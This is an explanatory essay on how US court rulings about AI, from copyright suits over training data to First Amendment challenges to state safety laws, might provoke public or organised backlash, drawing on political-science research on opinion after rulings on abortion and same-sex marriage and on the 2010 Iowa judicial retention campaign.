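# How Court Rulings on AI Could Trigger Backlash and Reshape the Politics of AI Regulation

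## What counts as backlash, and who can undo a court ruling

US courts are deciding a growing number of disputes about artificial intelligence. Authors, artists and publishers sue AI companies for training models on their work without permission. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits by spring 2026. Some people sue to stop others from making digital copies of their faces and voices. Companies sue states over new AI laws, often arguing that the laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Families and state governments sue the makers of chatbots over harm to users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on one day in October 2026.

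The losing side in a court case can appeal. It can also go outside the courts by asking a legislature for a different law, campaigning among voters, or going after the judges. Which of these can succeed depends on the kind of law the judge applied. Whether any of them counts as backlash depends on the definition, and writers on courts use the word in at least four ways.

### Four things people call backlash

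Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, a study of opposition to gay rights, note that scholars and journalists use "backlash" for several concepts, often interchangeably. They reserve the word for a large, hostile and lasting change in public opinion after something upsets the existing order. Showing such a backlash requires polls that put the same question to comparable samples before and after a ruling, and a drop that is still there a year or two later. If opinion of AI companies was already falling when a court ruled for one of them, a further fall proves little unless it is steeper. Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, ran this kind of test for same-sex marriage, using yearly estimates of opinion in all fifty states from 1992 to 2015 and looking only at changes within the state that had changed its law. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion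 Backlash and Public Attitudes*, looked for a lasting turn against gay rights and found none.

Opponents can organise without any such turn in average opinion. People who disliked a ruling from the start raise money, found groups, buy advertising and file new suits. Bishin and colleagues call this elite-led mobilisation rather than backlash, because politicians, interest groups or donors begin it. Researchers can use campaign-finance records, lobbying filings and the founding dates of groups to check whether the activity followed a ruling. AI companies were lobbying well before any judge ruled on training data, so their spending is evidence of a reaction only if it rises or changes target after a ruling.

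Legislative reversal is the easiest of the four to see and perhaps the easiest to misread. A statute that undoes a court's result is good evidence of backlash if the people who passed it name the ruling as their reason. New restrictions in other states are weak evidence, though many accounts of a backlash against same-sex marriage rely on them. Barclay and Flores point out that states copy one another's laws all the time, which political scientists call policy diffusion, and that a state may have had its own reasons to legislate. A ban in one state may therefore have nothing to do with a court decision in another.

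Attacks on the court target the judges or their powers, for example through a campaign to unseat them, a bill to take a class of cases away from them, or an open refusal to obey. Angry criticism alone doesn't count. The textbook case is Iowa, where voters in 2010 removed three judges after a 2009 decision legalised same-sex marriage. Even there, Bishin and colleagues argue that organised groups drove the result, citing campaign contributions and the number of voters who left the question blank. Federal judges are harder to remove because they serve for life. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction To The Federal Court System*, the House of Representatives has impeached only fifteen of them over alleged wrongdoing. Most of the big AI cases are in federal court, so this form of backlash has fewer openings there than it would against elected state judges.

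Scholars disagree about how hostile a response must be to count as backlash. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require that a movement want to return to an earlier social condition, pursue extraordinary goals by extraordinary means, and have entered mainstream debate. Mansbridge and Shames, in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, would reserve the term for acts of coercive power and exclude persuasion. By either definition, a trade association that persuades a committee to make a technical change to copyright law is not engaged in backlash. A looser standard suits AI better, since the technology is too new to have much of an earlier condition to return to. A response counts as backlash when it goes beyond disagreement and takes one of the four forms above, and a claim of backlash is of little use unless it specifies which one.

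### Who can reverse which ruling

Judges apply three kinds of law in AI cases, and each leaves a different body with the power to change the answer.

When a court ruling interprets a statute, Congress can undo it by amending the statute or passing a new one. For example, Congress could amend the Copyright Act to undo *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). In that case the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a start-up's use of a rival's editorial notes to train a legal search tool was not fair use, the defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Lawyers call such a change by Congress an override, and *Communication Breakdown* (2020) describes the power as central to keeping policymakers answerable to voters.

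Congress has the power to reverse a court's reading of a statute, but it may not use it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), an inventor had sold Marvel his patent on a toy that shoots foam string, for a lump sum and a 3% royalty with no end date. Neither side knew of a 1964 decision under which nobody owes patent royalties once the patent has expired. Marvel later learned of it and sued to stop paying. The justices kept the 1964 rule, acknowledging that a good argument against a precedent is not enough to overturn it. They reasoned that a precedent interpreting a statute is harder to overturn because critics can ask Congress to change the law. Congress had already turned down bills that would have changed the rule. So a statutory ruling that is easy to reverse in theory can still last half a century if the Court leaves the change to Congress and Congress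 doesn't act. The losers in a Supreme Court case on AI training would face the same problem.

Other rulings rest on common law, meaning rules such as negligence that judges, mostly state judges, have developed case by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a family sued a chatbot company after the death of a fourteen-year-old. A federal judge in Florida let the claims of negligence and failure to warn go forward in 2025, according to Chelle and Ahmad (2026) in *AI Regulation Report*, a student survey of AI cases. The parties later agreed to settle. A state legislature can narrow, widen or abolish common-law rules with an ordinary statute. *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a review by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes a California law that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah has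 a similar provision. Both states acted in anticipation of lawsuits, not in response to a ruling, so neither law counts as backlash. Congress can also displace state law across the country. It did something close to this in 1996 with Section 230, which shields online services from many suits over what their users post.

Constitutional rulings are the hardest to undo. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought a First Amendment challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. A federal appeals court has put the ban on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If the courts finally hold that such a ban violates the First Amendment, neither Minnesota nor Congress could overturn the decision by passing a law. An amendment to the US Constitution could,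 but it needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Coogan (2022), in *Reversals of Court decisions by amendment*, gives examples of amendments that reversed rulings, including the Sixteenth, which allowed a federal income tax, and the Twenty-sixth, which gave eighteen-year-olds the vote. Such amendments are so rare that politicians see little chance of passing one. When the Supreme Court ruled on birthright citizenship in 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that answering the decision would likely take an amendment, according to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026).

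The Supreme Court can also overturn its own rulings. By September 2018, the Congressional Research Service had counted at least 141 constitutional rulings that the Court later overturned. Legislators who cannot reverse a constitutional ruling can often limit its effect. Blackstone, in *An Analysis of Policy-Based Congressional Responses*, finds that Congress regularly uses ordinary legislation to modify the effect of such rulings. For instance, if a court struck down a state's ban on image tools, the state might instead punish people who publish the images. The federal Take It Down Act already does this, and it requires platforms to give victims a way to report the images. Many state constitutions are also far easier to amend than the federal one. Barclay and Flores count thirty states that wrote a ban on same-sex marriage into their constitutions between 1992 and early 2014.

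A single lawsuit can move from one of these categories to another. The company in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and the judge was cautious about accepting this so early in the case. If a higher court had fully accepted the argument, it would have turned a question of negligence, which any state legislature could have addressed by changing the law, into a constitutional question that no legislature could override.

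### From trial court to Supreme Court

A federal case starts in one of 94 district courts, where a single judge handles it through trial, though few civil cases get that far. The judge may dismiss a claim at the outset because the law offers no remedy even if the alleged facts are true, or may decide it before trial because nobody disputes the facts that matter. The loser can then go to a court of appeals, or circuit court, where three judges usually hear the case. Their published decision binds later panels and district courts in that circuit but not other circuits, so the law on AI training could differ between New York and California for some years.

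The Supreme Court can settle such a conflict, but it chooses its cases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Court hears fewer than 1% of the petitions it receives, and conflict between lower courts is among the usual reasons for taking one. When the Court refuses a case, the lower decision stands, but the refusal is not an endorsement. The Court also cannot review cases that depend entirely on state law. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, expects the justices to avoid AI for as long as they can, unless the circuits split on something important or a lower court threatens the industry's finances.

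Much of the news about these cases concerns injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue one at the end of a case as part of the remedy, or near the beginning to hold matters in place while the case goes on. To get an early injunction, a party has to persuade the judge, among other things, that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause it harm that a later victory could not repair. The judge has to predict the outcome from limited evidence, and sometimes the decision hardly addresses the main question. In the Minnesota case, the trial judge refused to suspend the law primarily because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Four weeks later, the appeals court suspended it. Neither order settles whether the law is constitutional.

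Appeals can also come before a case is over, as in the Thomson Reuters dispute. Anyone studying how the public or a legislature reacted to a case therefore has to specify which ruling they mean, because each refusal, suspension or partial judgment may draw its own response, and a later court may undo the ruling that prompted it.

Court cases over AI can take years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the court's list of filings ran to more than 1,300 entries and the trial judge was far from a final decision, according to Wilf-Townsend. He argues that the delay has itself tilted the result towards the companies. They invested enormous sums in the meantime on the assumption that training on copyrighted text was lawful, and few judges will want to declare a large part of the economy illegal. Wilf-Townsend tends to hope that the companies win on this point, but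 still thinks this is a bad way to reach the answer. Delay can also slow the adoption of AI, since a hospital that cannot tell who would be liable for a chatbot's mistake may not buy one.

### What safety regulation covers

Safety regulation here means legal duties on developers to assess, disclose and reduce the risk of serious harm from their systems. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act are the main American examples. Both apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only the largest training runs use. According to Alston & Bird, these companies face heavy penalties if they fail to meet safety obligations or report critical events, such as a security failure that causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

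Copyright law protects the owner of a work, and a likeness right protects a person whose face or voice somebody has copied. In both, an identifiable victim usually sues after the event. Safety law protects the public against harms that may not have happened yet, and a regulator or attorney general generally enforces it. A copyright suit, however large the damages, would not oblige a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities. In free-speech cases, the company sues the government and can challenge a safety law itself. A law that requires companies to publish safety plans or report incidents compels speech, and the First Amendment limits the state's power to do that. Of the three kinds of ruling, only a free-speech ruling could strike down safety rules directly. Copyright and likeness rulings would have to work through politics, by changing what companies lobby for and which laws legislators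 think they can pass.

### Why lawsuits might help or hinder new law

There is a reasonable argument that litigation pushes legislators to act. A suit puts a named victim and a set of internal documents in front of the public. A ruling against a company makes doing nothing expensive, and an industry that faces fifty sets of liability rules may come to prefer one statute. Even the prospect of lawsuits prompted California and Utah to act. Legislatures also need the pressure. Chelle and Ahmad cite a count of 1,080 AI bills introduced across the country in 2025, most of which did not become law, and conclude that courts are filling the gap with traditional common-law reasoning.

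The opposite expectation comes from the history of famous constitutional cases. *Roe's Backlash* (2008) lists the standard examples. After the Supreme Court cast doubt on the death penalty in 1972, thirty-five states passed new death-penalty laws within four years. *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, produced a powerful movement against abortion. A Massachusetts court's approval of same-sex marriage in 2003 led more than twenty states to ban it in their constitutions. If the pattern is general, a side that wins too much in court too early can lose the larger fight. Historians and lawyers dispute the pattern, especially for *Roe*. Greenhouse and Siegel (2011), in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, question the story that blames the Court for the conflict over abortion, and Franklin, in *Roe as We Know It*, argues that newer historical work substantially undermines that story.

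AI adds a difficulty that the older cases mostly lack, because either side may lose and seek to change the law. If authors lose their lawsuits over AI training, they may ask Congress for stricter rules on AI companies. If the companies lose, they may ask the same committees for a bill that shields them from liability and also ends state safety laws. Both would be reactions to a court ruling, but they would have opposite effects on safety regulation.

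A ruling's consequences, whatever their direction, depend on how several groups respond. Some people learn of the decision, which may or may not change their opinions. Organised groups take it up whether or not opinion has changed, and lobby state legislatures or Congress, which can act only on the parts of the ruling within their power. If a statute passes, its opponents can sue, and the law becomes settled only when they stop challenging it.

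## How public opinion moves after a court ruling

Political scientists have two main theories of how the public responds to a controversial court ruling, and they predict opposite movements. The first, the thermostatic response, holds that people want a certain amount of a policy and ask for less as the government supplies more. A liberal ruling should therefore make the public a little more conservative, and a conservative ruling a little more liberal. The second theory is legitimation. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans grant the Supreme Court a special authority because they associate it with the Constitution. If Dahl was right, some people who disliked a policy will accept it once the Court has endorsed it, and opinion should move towards the ruling.

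A ruling can also polarise the public, moving supporters and opponents further apart while average opinion stays the same. *Roe v. Wade* is the best-known example. *Backlash and Legitimation* (Ura 2014) summarises a 1989 study by Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki, which found that overall support for the Court's position did not rise after the ruling, but Catholics on average became more opposed to abortion and Protestants more favourable to it. Johnson and Martin later studied another abortion ruling and three death-penalty rulings, and also found no overall gain for the Court's side. Their results suggest that the first ruling on an issue may split the public in a way that later ones do not.

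### Polls taken before and after

The simplest test compares polls on the same question from before and after a ruling. Marshall collected 46 such pairs in two studies, published in 1989 and 2008, and found that opinion moved away from the Court's position as often as towards it.

That apparent lack of effect may reflect timing, since some of the second polls came soon after the ruling and others came years later. Using the first 18 pairs, Marshall estimated that opinion initially shifts about 7.4 points against the Court and then moves 2.2 points towards it each year. This implies a shift of about 5 points against the Court after one year, no net shift after a little more than three years, and a shift of nearly 4 points in its favour after five. Eighteen pairs are too few to be strong evidence alone, and opinion cannot keep moving at that rate for ever, but Ura found a similar pattern with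 a different method and many more rulings.

### Ura's model, step by step

Ura started from the political scientist James Stimson's public mood index. It combines several dozen series of poll questions, going back to the early 1950s, into a single yearly measure of how liberal or conservative the public's policy preferences are. Much of its movement comes from questions about taxing and spending, although attitudes to abortion and gay rights have increasingly moved with it.

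Ura built an index of the Court's rulings from the decisions that reached the front page of the *New York Times*. For each year, he subtracted the number of conservative decisions from the number of liberal ones. He then kept a running total of how far each year's figure was above or below the long-run average, so the index rises while the Court is unusually liberal and falls while it is unusually conservative. He built a similar index for important laws passed by Congress and also accounted for inflation and unemployment, since both affect how much government people want. The data cover the 54 years from 1956 to 2009.

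With his estimates filled in, the equation is:

*Change in mood this year = constant − 0.28 × last year's mood − 0.09 × this year's change in the Court index + 0.02 × last year's Court index + terms for Congress, inflation and unemployment*

The −0.09 is the immediate reaction. Each extra liberal decision moves mood 0.09 points in the conservative direction in the same year. The −0.28 is the rate at which mood returns to its long-run level, so 28% of any remaining gap closes each year. The 0.02 is a slow pull in the liberal direction that continues for as long as the Court index stays higher. Dividing the pull by the rate of return gives its eventual total, which Ura puts at 0.09 points per decision. (The rounded figures give 0.07, because the 0.02 is really closer to 0.025.)

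Suppose the Court issues five more liberal decisions than its average in one year, which is about the size of a typical year's change, and then returns to normal. Under Ura's estimates, mood would move as follows, where a minus sign means a move in the conservative direction. Each entry is rounded separately.

| Years after the decisions | What is left of the first reaction | Pull towards the Court | Net change in mood |
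|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −0.32 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.23 | +0.22 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.17 | +0.28 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −0.12 | +0.33 | +0.21 |
| Long run | 0 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

So the public first moves against the Court, returns to where it began after about two years, and ends up closer to the Court than before. Both theories are partly right, at different times. But the effects are small. Half a point is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation of the mood index, too small to notice in a single poll. Only a long run of decisions in one direction would shift opinion much.

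One objection is that justices may be following public opinion rather than influencing it. Ura re-estimated the model using the justices' ideology when they were nominated, which later changes in opinion could not have influenced, and the effects were slightly larger. He also repeated the analysis with decisions that did not make the front page and found no significant short-run or long-run effect.

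The biggest limit is that mood summarizes opinion on many issues. The model shows how the Court's general liberal or conservative leaning affects the public's, but it cannot show that people came to accept any one ruling. Ura also leaves open whether the public reacts to conservative decisions as it does to liberal ones.

The public reacts differently to laws passed by Congress. Each important liberal law eventually moves mood 0.26 points in the conservative direction, with no later recovery. Ura's results suggest that, at least in public opinion, a victory in a legislature may provoke more resentment in the long run than a victory in court, the opposite of what lawyers often warn campaigners.

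### Abortion rulings and the luck of the draw

Studies that follow opinion over time have trouble separating the effect of a ruling from the effects of other events. Chen, Levonyan and Yeh (2025), in *Can policies affect preferences?*, addressed this problem using the federal appeals courts. These courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, and a judge's background helps to predict how he or she will vote on abortion. Moving from a panel of three Republican appointees to a panel of three Democratic appointees raised the likelihood of a ruling for abortion rights by 29%. Whether a part of the country got such a ruling in a given year therefore depended partly on chance, unrelated to what people there already thought.

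Chen and colleagues collected all 145 appeals court rulings on abortion from 1971 to mid-2004 and matched them to the General Social Survey, a large national survey that has asked Americans the same abortion questions for decades. They combined the answers into an index, then compared people living under a ruling that favoured abortion rights with people living under one that went against them.

In the year of the ruling, Republicans in places with a ruling for abortion rights were more opposed to abortion by 0.11 to 0.46 of a standard deviation, depending on which of four statistical methods was used. All four estimates were statistically significant. Democrats moved in the same direction but by less, and only one of the four estimates was significant. The reaction was strongest over abortions that respondents might see as a matter of choice, such as when the woman does not want more children,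 and there was none over abortions to protect the mother's health. Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that each party responds mainly to the rulings it dislikes. For example, rulings against abortion rights had a negligible effect on Republicans.

Two years later the backlash had gone. Three of the four estimates for Republicans were close to zero, and the fourth showed a significant move towards the ruling. Chen and colleagues conclude that both parties' attitudes eventually follow the law. Their evidence that the backlash fades is much stronger than their evidence that people change sides, which depends heavily on the choice of method. Still, their timetable is very close to Ura's, although they studied a different kind of court and a single issue, and they have a much stronger claim to have found cause and effect.

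Ordinary people may learn of appeals court rulings through newspapers. Chen and colleagues found that big-city newspapers mentioned abortion rulings more often when the courts issued more of them. In an early draft, *Do Policies Affect Preferences?*, they also described a field experiment in which they randomly assigned 345 data-entry workers to transcribe newspaper reports of either liberal or conservative abortion decisions. Those who transcribed reports of the liberal decisions became more conservative on two measures of abortion attitudes.

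Chen and colleagues attribute the fading to the effort that protest, donations and organising take. If that effort is large compared with the burden of living with the new rule, most people eventually stop. Opposition that takes little effort can last. They contrast their result with work by the economist Brian Wheaton, who studied mostly state laws rather than court rulings and found that the backlash did not go away. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Wheaton's explanation is that people on both the left and the right move against a law when it threatens their ideological identity. Ura's data also show lasting resentment of statutes and passing resentment of rulings.

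### Whether it matters that a court decided

A cleaner way to compare courts with legislatures is to tell some people that a court made a decision and others that a legislature made the same one. Fontana and Braman (2012), in *Judicial Backlash or Just Backlash?*, did this with 2,000 American adults just before the November 2010 congressional elections. Some read no story. The others read one of four invented news stories, in which the Supreme Court or Congress had just established either a right to gay marriage or a right to carry a concealed weapon. Nearly all the readers believed the stories.

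Before the experiment, Fontana and Braman measured people's values on two scales. What they call hierarchical individualists favour self-reliance and traditional social roles, and tend to be Republicans. Egalitarian communitarians favour equality and collective provision, and tend to be Democrats.

Average support for gay marriage and for concealed weapons did not change detectably in any group. Views about which institution should decide such questions did change, depending on which side had won. Egalitarian communitarians rated the Court's competence 0.42 standard deviations higher when gay marriage came from the Court rather than Congress. Hierarchical individualists rated it 0.49 standard deviations higher when gun rights came from the Court. Neither group's rating changed significantly when the Court decided the issue the other group cared about. People who knew more about politics were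 more inclined to judge the institution by the result.

Fontana and Braman also report that the two sides moved further apart on the issue itself after a decision, and that a decision by the Court had a larger effect than one by Congress. Their tables support the first finding for gay marriage but give weaker support for the second. In the group that read nothing, an increase of one standard deviation in egalitarian values was associated with 0.50 of a standard deviation more support for gay marriage. That figure rose by 0.14 after the Court's decision and by a similar 0.12 after the act of Congress. The Court's larger overall effect comes mostly from the second scale, which measures individualism, and none of the changes on that scale is statistically significant. For concealed weapons, no change on either scale is statistically significant.

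The results on voting are more striking but less reliable. Hierarchical individualists became more likely to vote after reading about either ruling, and egalitarian communitarians became less likely. When the Court legalised gay marriage, the share of hierarchical individualists who were very likely to vote rose from 66% to more than 70%, while the share of egalitarian communitarians fell from 59% to 48%. This fits the usual account of backlash, in which the losers mobilise and the winners relax. The gun rights ruling had the opposite effect, since hierarchical individualists were the winners. Fontana and Braman admit that they had no theory to predict this. The regression behind the figures also gives nearly equal effects for the Court and for Congress, none of them significant by the usual standard.

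The experiment has other limits. Each person read one story and answered questions immediately, but a real ruling sets off months of argument. Both issues were already highly divisive, both decisions created a right, and nobody read about a lower court's decision.

In a similar test, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read one of four invented stories: a state court had legalised gay marriage, a state legislature had done so, a gay pride parade had taken place, or, for comparison, there was news about gun control policy. They then rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100, and gave their view of same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. Reading about gay marriage did not make people more hostile, even evangelical Christians and people who strongly favour social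 hierarchy. It made no difference whether a court or a legislature had acted.

An invented story about Oregon might not alarm anybody, so Bishin and colleagues gave the gun story to a new group in June 2013, days after the Supreme Court issued two major rulings in favour of same-sex couples. These people were no more hostile than those who had read the same story before the rulings. An earlier comparison in *Should We Fear Opinion Backlash on Gay Marriage?* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) found that people interviewed after the Court heard arguments in those cases were, if anything, warmer towards gay people than those interviewed before.

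A survey taken a few days after a ruling cannot show what people will think in a year. It is still strong evidence against a large immediate backlash, and according to the timetables of Ura and Chen, the reaction should be strongest in the first year. Guess and Coppock (2020) tested a related but more general claim, that people hold their views more strongly after meeting evidence or arguments against them. *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reports three large experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and none showed such an effect.

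Some evidence points the other way. Researchers at McGill University compared anti-gay bias across states before and after same-sex marriage became legal. Bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised it themselves, according to *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* in the McGill Reporter. In the 15 states that had not, bias had been falling but rose after the Supreme Court imposed same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the online magazine Inverse reported. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspected that the rise had since levelled off or reversed. *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) found a rise in hostility to homosexuality in Israel, among people whom a European survey happened to interview after news of the American ruling. These increases came in places where people had not chosen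 the change, which may be why they differ from Bishin's national findings. They are also more likely to be coincidental, since other things were happening in those states and in Israel at the same time.

### What people think other people think

A ruling can change what people think others believe without changing their own views. Tankard and Paluck tested this around *Obergefell* in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), using an experiment and a survey that followed the same people over time. The experiment had more than 1,600 participants, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. They read an article predicting either that the Court would rule for same-sex marriage or that it would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and they were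 more supportive themselves.

Tankard and Paluck then interviewed 1,063 people five times around the real decision. Over those five months, people's own opinions did not shift, but their estimates of other people's support rose sharply right after the ruling, among both liberals and conservatives, as Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* recounts. People are often reluctant to voice a view they believe is unpopular, so if a ruling persuades opponents that they are now in the minority, some may go quiet without changing their minds.

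A ruling can also shift perceptions of public opinion away from the Court's position. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* and let states ban abortion. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2024) reports surveys from before and after the decision, which found that it did not directly change personal opinions. About 60% of respondents supported legal abortion both before and after, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played*. But people came to think the public was more supportive of abortion than they had believed, whereas the *Obergefell* result would suggest the opposite. The researchers attribute this to heavy news coverage of opposition to the decision. One of them, Sean Westwood, points out in Dartmouth's *Support Rises for Abortion Rights After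 High Court Ruling* (2023) that the press covered the argument, the leaked draft and the final ruling, and mostly described a Court that might defy public opinion. The effect of a ruling on how people see public opinion may therefore depend as much on news coverage as on which side won.

Over a longer period, *Dobbs* looks more like a backlash. Treehouse Writers' *How Dobbs Increased Support for Abortion Rights*, a reprinted article by researchers who compared national surveys, argues that the ruling increased support for abortion rights after decades of little change. In 1975, 54% of Americans told Gallup that abortion should be legal in certain circumstances and 22% wanted a complete ban. In 2021 the figures were 48% and 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *Which Political Victories Cause Backlash?* describes a similar shift after a long stalemate, of about the same size among supporters of each party.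 In July 2026, The American Prospect's *A Stunning Shift in Public Opinion Post-Dobbs* reported on a book about the change by the political scientists Laurel Elder, Steven Greene and Mary-Kate Lizotte.

The two sets of findings may both be right, since the first compares surveys from around the ruling and the second covers several years. If the shift is real and has lasted four years, it conflicts with Ura's timetable, under which opinion should already have begun to move towards the Court. The simplest explanation is that *Dobbs* changed people's daily lives. Texas and 12 other states put strict bans into effect, so each year has brought new consequences for the public to react to. Most of the rulings researchers have studied had no such effect.

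### Whether surveys miss the anger

Despite all these findings of little or no change, people who believe in backlash can reasonably argue that average opinion could stay still while a minority becomes furious. A furious minority can decide an election, and a survey that measures only whether people agree with a ruling would miss that anger.

Bishin and colleagues asked respondents how much same-sex marriage mattered to them and how strongly they felt about it, and neither answer changed after the rulings of June 2013. Fontana and Braman asked about voting, which is a harder test of motivation than a question about feelings, and found changes. But in their gun experiment, the losing side lost enthusiasm. Together the two studies offer little support for the idea that losing in court reliably energises the losers.

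The reply is stronger on polarisation. Catholics and Protestants moved apart after *Roe*, as did egalitarians and traditionalists in the gay marriage experiment. Republicans and Democrats reacted to different abortion rulings. In each case, a national average would have understated the changes. The clearest split in the recent evidence is over the Court itself. Democrats' belief in the Court's legitimacy dropped significantly after the *Dobbs* leak and again after the decision, while more Republicans came to view the Court positively. Westwood was surprised that a single decision could have so large an effect.

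A more basic problem is that surveys cannot detect very small groups. If a ruling turned one American in a thousand into a committed activist, that would be more than 300,000 people, enough to build a national movement. A survey of 2,000 would include about two of them. So the evidence rules out a mass revolt much better than it rules out elite-led mobilisation.

### What this implies for rulings on AI

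The experiments by Fontana and Braman, Bishin and colleagues, and Tankard and Paluck did not involve rulings on AI, nor did the poll comparisons or the long-run studies. Applying their findings to AI means asking which of the older cases the AI cases resemble.

The most useful guide is Valerie Hoekstra's work, which Ura also summarises. Hoekstra studied how people reacted to Supreme Court cases that had started in their own communities, two about civil liberties and two about economic matters. People moved towards the Court's position when they had heard about the decision and had no strong view beforehand. Other researchers have mostly found the same in experiments. Hoekstra lists property rights, sexually explicit material and censorship among the subjects on which people usually have weak opinions. Disputes over AI raise versions of all three, in copyright suits over training data, bans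 on tools that make fake nudes, and free-speech challenges to state laws.

The public may still not accept what the courts decide. People with no opinion on fair use may have firm opinions about AI companies, or about what AI will do to their jobs, and may judge a ruling by who won. People in Fontana and Braman's experiment judged the Court and Congress this way. Few people can have had a view on whether copying a book to train a model is lawful before the lawsuits began. Many more probably have one about a stranger making a fake nude of a teenager. If so, legitimation is more likely in the copyright cases than after a ruling that struck down a ban on tools for making such images, because opinions about those images are already strong.

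Pollsters can measure how firm and how partisan these opinions are. When opinions are weak, many people answer "don't know," and answers change a lot with the wording of the question and differ when the same person is asked again a few months later. When opinions are partisan, Republicans and Democrats answer differently, and the gap is wider among people who follow politics closely. Asking only whether people are worried about AI reveals little about either, since someone can be very worried and have no view on what the law should be.

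Hoekstra's two conditions are also hard to meet together, because people never hear about most of the cases on which they have no strong views. Ura found effects only for decisions on the front page, and most AI rulings so far have come from trial judges, on motions that few people outside the industry follow. But a Supreme Court decision on AI training might be the first AI ruling to reach most of the public, and Johnson and Martin's work suggests that the first ruling on an issue is the most likely to divide people who have not yet taken sides.

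The Court's reputation makes that division more likely to follow party lines. Legitimation depends on trust in the Court, and since *Dobbs* Republicans and Democrats have differed sharply in how much they trust it. If the justices ruled that a state could not force AI companies to publish their safety plans, Republicans might accept the decision while Democrats took it as another reason to distrust the Court. The issue could then become partisan because of who decided it, even if the parties had not clearly differed on it before and the reasoning had nothing to do with party.

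The thermostatic response predicts that a ruling that weakens protection against AI should increase public demand for new rules, and a ruling that strengthens protection should reduce it. So a defeat for authors or for a state AI law could help the people who want Congress to act, and a victory could hurt them. If Ura and Chen have the timing right, the effect would be largest in the first year and mostly gone after two, and Congress often takes longer than that to pass a bill. The effect would last longer if the ruling kept causing new harm. For example, if a court blocked a law against fake nudes and the number of victims kept rising, the public would have a new reason to object each year, as it has had since *Dobbs*.

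## How organised groups turn a ruling into a political fight

A few thousand determined people can remove a judge or get a measure onto a ballot without changing anybody's mind. Bishin and colleagues developed the theory of elite-led mobilisation to explain this. By "elites" they mean people with influence over others, so a small-town pastor can qualify. On gay rights, they describe founders of national groups and big donors at the top, such as James Dobson of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family. Below them are the strategists and lobbyists who run state branches and draft bills, and then the local preachers, candidates and churchgoers who persuade people they know.

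Organised groups want to change policy, but they also need money and members to keep going. A court ruling helps with both because it is news and fundraisers can present it as proof of an urgent threat. Bishin and colleagues report that opposition to gay rights was among the most effective subjects for raising money from evangelicals. An organisation can therefore have good reasons to fight a ruling even if few of its members have noticed it.

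Organised groups can turn a ruling into a political fight without first changing public opinion. They find people who already agree with them, tell them about an upcoming vote and get them to turn out. This works best in contests that most people ignore. Organisers who cannot win on the original issue may switch to another, which the political scientist Vesla Weaver calls frontlash. An AI company that lost a copyright case, for example, might campaign about competition with China, since few voters would sympathise with a complaint about licence fees.

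### Iowa, 2009 to 2012

In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Varnum v. Brien*, that the state's ban on same-sex marriage violated the Iowa constitution. Opponents first tried to amend the constitution, which is a slow process in Iowa. *Letter from Iowa* (Pettys, 2011) explains that two successive legislatures have to approve an amendment, with an election in between, before it goes to voters. Democrats in the legislature blocked the first step.

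The opponents then turned to the judges. Iowa's governor appoints the justices, but every eight years voters decide whether each one stays, with no rival candidate on the ballot. No justice had lost one of these votes since the system began in 1962. Three of the seven were due to face voters in November 2010.

Bob Vander Plaats, a businessman who had just lost the Republican primary for governor, launched a campaign against all three justices in August 2010. Two of the national groups that joined him, the American Family Association in Mississippi and the National Organization for Marriage, then based in New Jersey, supplied nearly $700,000 of the roughly $800,000 that opponents of the justices spent. The justices' supporters spent about half as much. The justices refused to raise money for themselves, and the group that advertised on their behalf started less than three weeks before the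 vote. More than a hundred pastors agreed to preach against the justices on the three Sundays before the vote. The question was on the back of the ballot, so advertisements told people to turn it over.

Voters removed all three justices, two of them by 54% to 46% and the third by 55% to 45%.

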